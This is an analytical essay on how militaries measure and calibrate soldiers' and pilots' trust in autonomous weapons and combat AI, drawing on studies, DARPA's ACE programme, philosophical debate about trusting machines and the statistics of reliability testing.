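The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to work out how to establish that military AI is trustworthy, with particular attention to the people using it. As part of this, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey began writing a trust questionnaire for autonomous weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explained in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that existing questionnaires were unsuitable because researchers had mostly developed them with civilians or young service members who had little field experience, and because their general questions didn't cover the particular demands of depending on a weapon in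 battle. The new questionnaire asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire, guarding a flank and not shooting their own side.

The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six kinds of event. Thirteen played a tabletop war game with the lethal drones and armed four-legged robots that the Army might have in 2030 and 2040. Ten watched demonstrations of drones that drop munitions. Twenty-six used a lethal drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment, 18 took part in three weeks of mock combat, and 23 tried out weapons and sensors on a shared network. The other 24 attended live-fire events.

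The live-fire events came closest to testing whether trust follows performance. Eighteen soldiers in three groups used drones to drop training rounds on static targets, and the drones' success varied between groups. By comparing the groups' answers, the researchers might have learned how much a drone's success affects trust. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers trained with the quadruped, which malfunctioned, and only four zeroed its weapon (adjusted the sights so that it hits where it aims) and completed a round of practice.

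Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on soldiers' trust. That overstates its value, because their paper describes methods and gives no trust levels for this or any other event. Anyone who distrusted those drones afterward would have judged their reliability correctly.

Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. In a good trust questionnaire, these groups should correspond to recognisable parts of trust. Three of the four groups did, covering following the mission plan, negligence or danger, and how the machine compared with a soldier. In the fourth, questions that expressed trust counted negatively when they should have counted positively. The researchers suspected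 that some questions were confusing, including some that asked two things at once. The odd group may also partly be noise, because the analysis used a total of 67 soldiers from three events, which is rather few for this method.

A soldier who fills in a form after an exercise also has to sum up several hours in one answer. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tried to avoid this by asking people about their trust throughout the mission. They put 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator to direct four drone wingmen against enemy air defences. The drones' combined sensors gave each possible target a score, and a score above 80 per cent meant the target was probably real and not a decoy. In some missions these scores were misleading. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on a cockpit tablet at any time, and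 the scale blinked if 45 seconds passed without an entry. This gives a much more detailed record, but a pilot in combat is unlikely to want a blinking scale, and being asked about trust every 45 seconds may make people more suspicious.

### Watching what they do

A more basic worry is that how much people say they trust a machine may not match how they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator handled four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation was available for all four tasks. Aviators could switch it on themselves, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five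 minutes. The automation was about 70 per cent accurate in two trials and 90 per cent accurate in the other two.

Aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology also reported more trust after the trials, but neither kind of trust predicted how long they used the automation. Use depended on the task. Over the 68 trials (four for each of 17 aviators), they switched on the automation without prompting in 59 trials for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for the radio and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

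An experiment with 17 people can miss a real connection, so this result does not prove that trust has no influence on use. The participants were also in no danger, and distrusting a fuel-management program in a laboratory has less serious consequences than distrusting a gun. But the result is another reason to treat surveys of trust as weak evidence of use. An overloaded operator may let a machine drive even though he dislikes it, because he has to answer the radio.

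Operators' behaviour reflects more than trust. Researchers can record how often people hand over a task, accept advice or override the machine, and how quickly they respond to an alert. These records are very useful because they show what people do, which is what affects the outcome, but they don't show why. An operator who leaves the stop button alone may have checked the target and agreed with the machine, trusted it without looking, or fallen asleep.

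### Pilots aboard an aircraft that flies itself

Pilots have had to depend on combat software while sitting in the aircraft it flies. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Air Combat Evolution programme. Its aims, according to DARPA's *ACE*, included methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy. The agency wants a pilot to be able to direct a wider battle while software handles the close-range manoeuvring known as a dogfight, which the pilot cannot do while repeatedly checking on the dogfight.

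In a 2020 simulator contest, the software beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. From December 2022 to September 2023, the programme made 21 test flights with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots who can switch the software off. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that in September 2023 the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16, and that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

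These published accounts of the 21 flights give no results on pilots' trust. Officials also declined to give the software's win-loss ratio, citing national security (Breaking Defense, 2024). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether trust followed performance in the X-62A.

An untouched safety switch does not show how much the pilot trusted the software. A safety pilot is there to prevent an accident, and would leave the switch alone while the software lost a dogfight safely. A pilot who trusted the software too much would also leave it alone. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), a former manager of the programme, noted that developers of self-driving cars count the miles between occasions when the software hands over control or a person takes over, and proposed counting hours in the same way for combat aircraft. This measure is also ambiguous, because the number would fall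 if the software got worse or if the pilots got more nervous.

Javorsek also objected to the order in which pilots meet the technology. Car companies introduced driver assistance one feature at a time, with a person supervising, so performance and trust could grow together. The Air Force was trying to go almost straight to full autonomy with one or two test aircraft. He pointed to an earlier system that automated only the last part of aiming a gun at a ground target, which gave pilots a fair chance to see whether it did that one difficult job well. In test flights in 2017, it improved performance substantially, and every pilot's comments were positive.

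The programme did study trust directly, mostly in other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. DARPA also held a simulator event on trust in January 2023 and planned to continue with flights in the X-62A later that year.

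*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt by researchers from the Iowa laboratory to turn such recordings into a measure of trust. Nine pilots flew nine live scenarios. While an autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight, the pilot worked on a separate mission-management task and monitored the agent. The researchers combined how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload. They found these indicators promising when compared with ordinary trust questionnaires, but could not yet tell whether a pilot's trust was too high, too low or appropriate.

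Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, later tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. The programme partly funded the work. With the aid, pilots performed better on their tasks, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. The combat manoeuvres were real, but the experimenters simulated the software's control of the aircraft. This is another case in which a design feature raised trust. It is a better one than most because the aid helped pilots look at the right thing, but it does not show that the extra trust was warranted.

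Pilots can't easily fake physical measurements and needn't stop work to provide them, but the body has no separate signal for trust. Ranes and her colleagues left physiological data out of their analysis because the suitable measures all track arousal, which indicates stress better than trust. A pilot's heart will race in a hard turn whether the pilot or the machine is flying. Eye movements are more informative, but pilots also learn to scan their instruments by habit, so a glance at the autonomy display doesn't necessarily mean suspicion. Equipment problems can also limit the data. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, the researchers lost much of the data from a wrist sensor because of the cockpit's metal shell, and were left mainly with heart-rate variability.

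### Learning the wrong lesson

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was justified. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) explains this using a definition from Okamura and Yamada. Taylor works for SoarTech, a contractor that studied pilots' trust in dogfighting software. The definition uses three probabilities: the machine's real chance of success (P_auto), the person's chance of success by hand (P_man), and the person's estimate of the machine's chance (P_trust).

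- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

A pilot who would win 60 per cent of certain fights by hand should hand them to the software only if it would win more often. He will wrongly hand over control if he believes the software would win 75 per cent when it would really win 50, and wrongly keep control if he believes it would win 50 per cent when it would really win 80.

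The definition deals only with who should do the job, so it misses the case where an operator is right to use a machine but overestimates its reliability, which matters for weapons. An operator might judge 98 per cent of passing vehicles correctly and think the road vehicle judges 99.99 per cent correctly, when it actually judges 99.9 per cent correctly. He is right to use it, so he does not count as over-trusting. But he expects one error in 10,000 encounters and will get about ten, so he may well check its judgements too little.

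Both inequalities also contain P_auto, which only testing the machine can establish. Operators mostly have to guess it from the few encounters they have seen, so luck has a large influence on their estimates. If 50 crews each receive the same model of road vehicle, and it makes an error in one encounter out of 50 on average, about 33 crews will see no errors in their first 20 encounters (0.98 to the power of 20 is about 0.67) and will have reason to think the vehicle flawless. The other 17 will see at least one error and have reason to think it dangerous, although the vehicles are identical.

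Crews who have seen no errors from a machine are at risk of automation bias. The less they check its output, the less likely they are to notice its first error, so they keep trusting it. In 2003, for instance, American Patriot missile crews accepted their system's mistaken identification of friendly aircraft.

The aviators in Ranes's experiment used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent accurate as when it was 90 per cent accurate, although it was wrong three times as often at the lower level. This does not demonstrate automation bias. Greater use went with higher scores overall (about one extra point for every 10 per cent increase in use), so relying on the automation may have been sensible at both levels. The aviators also reported no drop in workload when they used it, which Ranes and her colleagues take as a sign that they kept monitoring it. Five minutes was also a short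 time in which to learn how accurate the automation was. Soldiers on a quiet road would see far fewer errors to learn from than these aviators did.

Crews that see the vehicle make an early error are more likely to stop using its autonomous mode. Once they switch to manual, they no longer see what the vehicle would have done on its own, so they get no evidence that could change their minds. Crews that trust the vehicle too much keep using the autonomous mode and may eventually catch a mistake.

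People differ in how strongly they react. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 volunteers to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. The volunteers reported rises and falls in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The researchers then fitted an equation to each person's reports:

new trust = A × old trust + B × recent performance + a constant

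"Recent performance" was the rate at which the robots had lately been finding survivors, minus their average rate so far. Each person had one set of numbers for when the search was going better than usual and another for when it was going worse. The further A is below 1, the faster old trust fades, so the person reacts more quickly.

For about 59 per cent of the volunteers, trust changed at roughly the same speed in good and bad spells. Another 32.6 per cent lost trust quickly and gained it slowly. In the equations fitted to that group, trust adjusted about four times as fast in bad spells as in good ones. About 8 per cent, or roughly four people, showed the opposite pattern.

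If soldiers resemble these volunteers, an early error would do lasting damage to the trust of perhaps a third of them, while a lucky start would produce lasting over-trust in far fewer. The resemblance is very uncertain, because the volunteers rated their trust in a harmless search and could not refuse to use the robots, so nobody observed actual disuse. In the equations for the quick-to-lose group, B is negative, which oddly means that better performance would slightly lower trust. The model may therefore be fitting some noise, and the split between groups deserves more confidence than the exact speeds at which trust changed.

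A trainer can try to correct for luck. Taylor points out that calibrating trust sometimes means telling people to trust the machine less, which few manufacturers will want to do. His team built a virtual-reality display for pilots that showed whether the software rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first indicator useful, and some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute, and it would be useful only if it had been shown to be reliable.

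Training can also show soldiers the errors that a short trial leaves out. Mezzacappa and colleagues designed their virtual environment to reproduce difficulties and mistakes that had come up in the tabletop game and the mock combat. An instructor could use such a simulator to show every crew the software mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle, an error that some crews would otherwise not see for months. Major Daniel Yurkovich, a Marine Corps officer, suggested going further and letting marines train their robot's software themselves in a game before taking it into the field, but his experiment on the idea was inconclusive, Government Executive reported. However, if a simulator shows an error every ten minutes, soldiers may conclude that the real machine fails that often and leave it switched off. The instructor therefore has to tell them the true error rate, which someone must already have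 measured.

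## Whether a machine can be trusted for its values as well as its record

A soldier who knows a weapon's true error rate knows how often it fails, but not why. That is enough for most equipment, but Heather Roff and David Danks argued in *Trust but Verify* (2018) that it is not enough for an autonomous weapon. A soldier trusts a rifle because it nearly always fires, and trusts a fellow soldier partly because he knows what that person cares about. Roff and Danks think autonomous weapons call for the second kind of trust, and that soldiers have had no way to develop it in such weapons.

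### The argument

Roff and Danks start from a kind of trust that depends only on how predictable or reliable something is, and that people can have in any artefact. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) repeats their example of a driver who trusts his car to start in the morning without knowing how it works. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call this thin trust. It means knowing what something will do, and it works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why it will do it, which gives a person some idea of what to expect in new conditions. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation.

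Roff and Danks then claim that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough for thin trust in the changing conditions of war. If so, soldiers need thick trust in it, which requires understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions. The way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons prevents soldiers from gaining this understanding. The paradoxical conclusion in the slides is that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

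A lot depends on their definition of an autonomous weapon, which is more demanding than the Pentagon's because the weapon must also recognise and respond to changes of context and make plans that go beyond its immediate goal. The radar-hunting Harpy hardly qualifies, and neither does a road vehicle that shoots at passing tanks. The vehicle would come closer if its commander could order it to keep enemy armour off the road until morning, and it could then move to a wood, wait, and let one tank pass in order to catch four. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the similar example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing in advance how it will move through the room or what it will classify as hostile.

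### Handlers, shared training and a new way of buying

The slides propose three changes, and Roff and Danks suspect that armies may need all of them. A specialised handler could look after the weapon, as handlers do with military dogs. The whole unit could train with it, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and buy weapons so that everyone concerned understands what the weapons are for.

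Wood (2026) develops the idea of a handler in detail in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. The handler joins while the software is still being trained, studies the data and the mistakes, and tries to trick or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether to release the weapon and is responsible for what it does. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining. Wood thinks this works through familiarity more than transparency, much as a tank commander can feel that something is off in his vehicle before he can say what it is.

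Keeping a handler with one weapon from its training to its repair takes more people, because the handler cannot run many at once. Handlers can also become attached to their machines, which is a problem when an army buys robots so that it can lose them instead of people. Wood cites a 2009 report about a bomb-disposal soldier who, with tears in his eyes, brought a wrecked robot to the repair shop and asked for "Scooby-Doo" to be put back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

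Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into a vehicle before the mission, so that the handler can lose the vehicle without losing his partner. But an army that can move the software between vehicles can also copy it into hundreds of them. Wood himself warns that an error, unlike a dog's mistake, can spread across networked weapons.

A more serious doubt is that a handler's familiarity may itself be only a record. It comes from the cases he happened to see, so luck affects it just as it affects a crew that sees no errors in its first 20 encounters, and retraining the software may make some of it out of date. Wood points out that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist better understands why animals behave as they do. Wood takes this as a sign that trust comes from familiarity, but it could equally be a sign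 of over-trust, and he concedes that owners don't always predict the animal's behavior as well as the psychologist does.

Training with the whole unit would help the infantryman who never operates the vehicle but has to cross its field of fire. But it would take time from the unit's other training, and low-stakes missions leave out the situations in which soldiers most need to know what the weapon will do. Changing how weapons are bought would probably be even slower, because soldiers would have to be involved before the software was finished and again whenever the supplier changed it. Roff has since argued, in an interview with the Carnegie Council, that an organisation will not use even the best machine as its designers intended if its culture and training are not ready for it.

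Their claim that current practice prevents deep trust is slightly out of date. At Fort Carson and elsewhere, soldiers handled armed robots long before the army was ready to adopt them. But they generally work with software that someone else has already trained, which Wood compares to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger. He also notes that the Pentagon's directive calls for personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of AI without explaining how they are to get it.

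British officials have adopted a milder version of the argument. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with the defence laboratory Dstl, attributes different remedies to Roff and Danks: better training for operators, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It matches each remedy to JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, published in November 2024. The rules are sensible, but a ministry could follow them all without anyone learning what, if anything, a machine values.

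### Unpredictable details and predictable limits

A weapon's behavior can have predictable limits even when its details are unpredictable. A commander who orders an autonomous vehicle to hold a road until morning may not know which wood it will hide in, but he can be confident that it will stay east of the river if a tested map limit keeps it there. He is in much the same position with a human platoon when he lets its lieutenant choose the route.

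Danks told Increment that he didn't think anyone in a military chain of command would want to use a truly unpredictable weapon. Wood adds that using one would be illegal, because the law of war requires soldiers to be able to control a weapon's effects and direct it at lawful targets. The weapons worth debating are therefore at least broadly predictable. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland writes that people who talk about trust accept some uncertainty about what an AI system will decide to do, while lawyers usually ask whether a responsible operator can reliably guide it. One way to control a weapon is to limit where and when it operates.

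Even with such limits, people have to trust the weapon's choice of targets inside them. A designer can draw a line around a village, but not around civilians, who move about. In Danks's example, a limit could keep the robot inside the room but could not determine whom it classifies as hostile there. Roff and Danks's claim about unpredictability holds up best for this choice of targets, which is what matters to the people in the room. Danks wants a human to make a go/no-go decision before the weapon starts its mission, since nobody may be able to recall it afterwards. That person has to judge what the weapon is likely to do once it is out of reach.

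### Trust, betrayal and politics

Some philosophers think people can rely on machines but not trust them. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. (Baier uses "reliance" for an attitude, while research on operators uses it for a behaviour.) If a sentry falls asleep and a tank gets through, the infantry down the road can justly resent him. If the tank gets through because ice covered the road vehicle's camera, it is just as dangerous, but it would be silly to resent the camera.

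*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this kind of distinction to AI. It argues that AI cannot be trusted on the affective account, which requires emotions, or on the normative account, which requires that others can hold the trusted party responsible for its actions. It grants that AI meets the conditions of a "rational" account, but classes this as a form of reliance. If Ryan is right, Roff and Danks are asking soldiers for an attitude that makes no sense towards a weapon, and boot camp will not change that.

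In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) suggest in reply that positive expectations of how an AI system will behave may be enough for trust, whatever its intentions. They admit that they are adapting the word "trust". The change of meaning matters little, because an infantryman deciding whether to cross the field of fire at night faces the same choice whether or not his attitude is called trust.

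Balis and O'Neill also note that the party people trust will often include the system's supplier. A company that hid a fault, or an official who approved the vehicle without reading the test report, would betray the infantry in Baier's full sense. Ryan's practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from people like these. The same worry applies to Wood's proposal that handlers see the machine as a collaborator, whether or not it is one, and answer for its mistakes. A corporal could then take the blame for a fault that a contractor introduced.

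*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) raises a political objection. It draws on Maja Zehfuss's argument that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war, and finds a similar use of "trust" in American, British and Australian defence documents. The documents discuss how to make machines trustworthy, but not whom the machines will be used against or why. The Royal Australian Navy, for example, assumes that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". Britain's defence AI strategy treats ethical issues and questions of trust as things that must not "impede" responsible development. An American naval committee wrote in 2017 that adversaries would almost certainly tolerate less trust in their autonomous systems.

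These quotations are good evidence of how defence ministries write, but weaker evidence that the writing has any effect. The study acknowledges that it did not trace effects on policy, practice or audiences. It also focused on documents that use the language of trust, so it can't show how large a part that language plays in military planning generally.

Even so, test results cannot resolve the objection. A road vehicle that never made a wrongful engagement would have the same record whether an army used it to defend a town or to hold one it had seized illegally. But a government with an excellent reason to fight still needs to know whether the vehicle can distinguish a bus from a tank. Wood connects the two questions with an example in which peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone deeply untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting an equal enemy trusts the same drone, because the missions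 differ.

### Dispositions without values

Roff and Danks ask soldiers to understand both values and dispositions, but these are different things. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is disposed to shatter when dropped, and a thermostat to turn on the heating when the room gets cold, but neither values anything. A weapon can be disposed to hold fire when a target is unclear in the same way. Moral considerations can influence the designers of a technology, but on the ordinary view, which *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) states bluntly, they do not influence what the technology does.

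Wood uses a scheme by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words people use about trust and sorted them into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Reliability and capability make up performance trust, and sincerity and ethics make up moral trust. Wood doubts a machine could be sincere. He thinks soldiers could reasonably call an opaque weapon ethical if it always held back when targets were unclear or the expected harm to civilians was high, though he admits "ethical" is an awkward word.

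Unlike a narrow disposition, values carry over to new situations, and this is the main reason to want them in a weapon. A soldier who cares about civilians will spare a family in an ox cart or a captured army lorry, even if his training covered neither. A vehicle that holds fire only when the target resembles a bus may fire on them.

Chhogyal and colleagues tried to put it into a formula for one software agent assessing another:

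trust = α × trust from the other's record + β × trust from knowledge of the other

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. The second part is the number of values the two agents share, minus the number of the first agent's values that conflict with the other's. Suppose a commander values holding the road, saving ammunition and sparing civilians, and a weapon shares the first two values but has one opposed to the third. The score is 2 − 1 = 1, so he should trust the weapon somewhat, which is absurd. Weighting each value would fix that, but the model also assumes that designers program values explicitly, and writing "spare civilians" into a program doesn't enable it to recognise a civilian.

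A sceptic might say that a disposition is only reliability across many situations. Giubilini quotes an account by Mariarosaria Taddeo in which artificial agents judge one another by comparing the share of successful actions with a threshold, and he wonders whether this is still trust. Perry, in *Trust But Verify*, a US Air Force paper on language models, proposes judging the models by character, competence and control, and compares them using benchmarks that include ethics and truthfulness. A score on an ethics benchmark is still a record of test results, in this case on moral questions.

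The sceptic is right about dispositions that people know only from tests. But a glassmaker can tell from the material that a wine glass is fragile, even if nobody ever drops it. Someone who knows how a machine works can sometimes predict its behaviour in the same way.

### Two vehicles with the same record

Suppose two armed road vehicles go through the same 5,000 encounters on a test range in dry summer weather without a mistake. One follows a rule that engineers wrote and the commander has read. It fires at anything that has a hot engine, carries a gun barrel at least three metres long and fails to answer a friendly radio signal. The other learned from pictures of tanks and civilian traffic, and nobody can state which features it uses to identify a target.

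The records justify putting either vehicle on a similar road in summer equally well. But knowing the rule also lets the commander predict what the vehicle will do in situations that never arose on the range. It might mistake a lorry carrying a long steel pipe for a tank, so he can keep such lorries off the road. It might fire on a friendly tank with a broken radio. It will fire on an enemy crew that drives up under a white flag, because the crew meets all three conditions and the rule makes no exception for surrender. To prevent that, he needs either a soldier watching who can stop the vehicle or a different road.

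The trained vehicle may have learned to look for gun barrels, or it may have learned that tanks on the range raised dust or came from the east, where the test staff parked them. Each of these rules would fit all 5,000 encounters, but they would lead to different decisions if a bus arrived from the east on a snowy road. The vehicle may even have learned a better rule than the engineers' own, in which case it would spare the lorry with the pipe. The commander cannot tell which rule it learned without testing it on the range with pipes, snow and white flags.

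His advantage with the rule-based vehicle has limits. He knows what it will do if such a lorry appears, but not how many such lorries use the road, or how often the thermal camera mistakes a sun-warmed roof for an engine. The software that finds gun barrels in the picture was probably trained on examples too, so that part of the vehicle is as hard to understand as the other vehicle. And an enemy who learns the rule can disguise his barrels.

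The commander knows how the vehicle works, and none of that knowledge concerns values. He can better protect a surrendering crew because he knows the vehicle does not care about them. If a weapon's mechanism is simple enough to understand, a mechanical explanation can therefore serve much of the purpose for which Roff and Danks wanted an understanding of values. The mechanism of a weapon that plans ambushes may well be too complex, in which case its commander will have to rely far more on its record and on how many encounters that record contains.

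## How many trials it takes to demonstrate reliability

A commander who fields the road vehicle after forty test encounters without a mistake may overestimate its reliability. A vehicle that attacked one civilian car in 14 would produce the same clean record about one time in twenty. Statisticians can calculate fairly precisely how long a test has to be once someone decides how rare mistakes must be and how much risk of passing a vehicle that makes them more often is tolerable.

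### A record without mistakes

In a test for wrongful engagements, a trial is one encounter with something the vehicle should not attack, such as a bus, a tractor or a friendly tank. The vehicle succeeds if it holds fire. Its reliability, R, is the probability that it succeeds in any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in the next, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ.

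The danger for the tester is that a vehicle below the required standard passes by luck. A vehicle just below the standard passes with a probability of about Rⁿ, and worse vehicles pass less often. A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of being fooled therefore needs enough trials to bring Rⁿ down to 0.05. Confidence, C, is one minus that risk, so the condition is

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the length of the test:

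n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The last column below assumes a test range that can stage 40 encounters a day.

| Reliability to show | Error rate | Confidence | Trials needed, with no errors | Days on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 90% | 22 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 95% | 59 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 | 75 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 749 |

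Dividing three by the highest acceptable error rate gives the approximate number of error-free trials needed to demonstrate reliability with 95 per cent confidence. Each extra nine in the required reliability multiplies that number by ten, so 99 per cent takes about 300 trials and 99.9 per cent about 3,000.

A confidence level of 95 per cent means that a vehicle just below the standard would fail about 95 of every 100 such tests. A vehicle that passes may still have less than a 95 per cent chance of being good, because if most of the designs that companies submit are bad, a fair number of those that pass will be bad too.

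A vehicle that never fired would pass all these tests, so the army also needs trials with enemy tanks. It might accept a vehicle that stops at least nine tanks in ten, and stopping 22 out of 22 would demonstrate that rate with 90 per cent confidence. The software must use the same firing threshold in both sets of trials. Otherwise engineers could raise the threshold for the buses and lower it for the tanks, without showing that the vehicle can pass both tests with the same setting.

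On the busy road with 200 vehicles a day, a weapon that has passed 299 trials but is only 99 per cent reliable would still make two wrongful engagements a day, more than any commander could accept.

### When the vehicle makes a mistake

A tester can allow for an error by running more trials, since an unreliable vehicle is unlikely to make only one error in a long test. To show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs 299 trials with no errors, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

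The tester has to choose among these plans before starting. If he plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one error, a vehicle that errs once in 100 encounters has two ways to pass, and the chance of accepting it rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

A short test also rejects many good vehicles. One that errs once in 200 encounters makes half the errors the 99 per cent standard allows, but it gets through 299 trials without an error only about 22 per cent of the time (0.995 to the power of 299). To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a vehicle could err only about once in 2,800 encounters. A fairer plan would run about 1,940 trials and allow up to 12 errors. It is just as likely to reject a vehicle that errs once in 100, and it passes one that errs once in 200 about 82 per cent of the time. It also takes more than six times as long, so the manufacturer and the army may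 well disagree about who should pay for it.

Engineers who see the vehicle attack a bus will sensibly want to fix the software and start again, but repeating the test makes a pass weaker evidence of reliability. If the fixes achieve nothing and the vehicle still errs once in 100 encounters, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time it repeats the 299 trials, and about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An official therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

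A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Testers therefore can't simply add results from before the repair to the new version's total, which is a problem for an army that wants to update its weapons every few weeks.

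Even when every fix works, progress slows. Testers find the most frequent faults first, and those that remain take longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### Thirty runs of the same bus

Range time is expensive, so testers like to set up a scene once and run it many times. They might build 100 scenes, such as a school bus at dusk or a tractor with a long trailer, and run each 30 times. Software that recognises the school bus on the first run will very probably recognise it on the next 29, so those runs add much less evidence than 29 new scenes would. If the vehicle makes no mistake in the 3,000 runs, the result is therefore weaker evidence of 99.9 per cent reliability than it seems.

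Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They divide the number of observations by what they call the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scene and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same scene. The correlation is 0 if the runs are as different as runs of separate scenes, and 1 if each merely repeats the others. With a correlation of 0.2,

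3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 3,000 / 6.8 ≈ 441

The 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 441 independent trials, which support a claim of roughly one error in 150 encounters at 95 per cent confidence, not one in 1,000. Repeating the same 100 scenes more times would hardly help, because with this correlation the total can never exceed the equivalent of 500 independent trials. If the testers ran 600 scenes five times each, the same 3,000 runs would be equivalent to about 1,667 independent trials.

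The formula is only approximate for a test without errors, because statisticians derived it for averages. The correlation is also hard to estimate. Testers would normally check whether errors cluster in particular scenes, but here there are no errors to check. They could instead use the mistakes of an earlier version of the software, or the scores the software gives each vehicle, which vary even when its decisions are right. If a simulation feeds the software identical images in every run, the correlation may be 1, in which case thirty runs count as one.

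### Five hundred vehicles

An error rate that looks tolerable for one vehicle may be too high for a fleet. If an army deploys 500 road vehicles, and each has ten encounters a day with things it should not engage, the fleet has 5,000 such encounters a day. At one error per 1,000 encounters, it would make an average of five wrongful engagements a day, or about 1,800 a year.

Cutting this to one a year would require the error rate to fall to about one in 1.8 million. Showing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 5.5 million trials without a mistake. The whole fleet would need three years to meet that many vehicles.

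Littlewood and Strigini derived a formula for how likely an observer who began with no opinion should think it that a system will keep running without failure. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. The same formula applies to encounters. After 299 clean trials, the chance that the fleet gets through its first day (5,000 encounters) without a wrongful engagement is 299 / 5,299, or about 6 per cent. After 2,995 clean trials, it is about 37 per cent.

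Five errors a day is also only an average. The 500 vehicles run copies of one program, so they share its faults. If a bus company repaints its buses in a colour that the software confuses with military paint, every vehicle that meets one may fire on it. An average of five wrongful engagements a day could then mean 500 on one morning and none for the next 99 days. A commander who loses confidence in one vehicle can switch it off while he investigates, but he may not hear about a shared fault until the vehicles have fired on most of the buses.

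An army might try to prevent this by installing two programs from different teams and letting the gun fire only when both identify a target. If each program mistakes one bus in 1,000 for a target, the gun will fire on one in a million, but only if their errors are independent. Aircraft engineers had the idea of combining programs in this way decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 versions of a program. On a million inputs, the versions failed 0.07 per cent of the time on average. They failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

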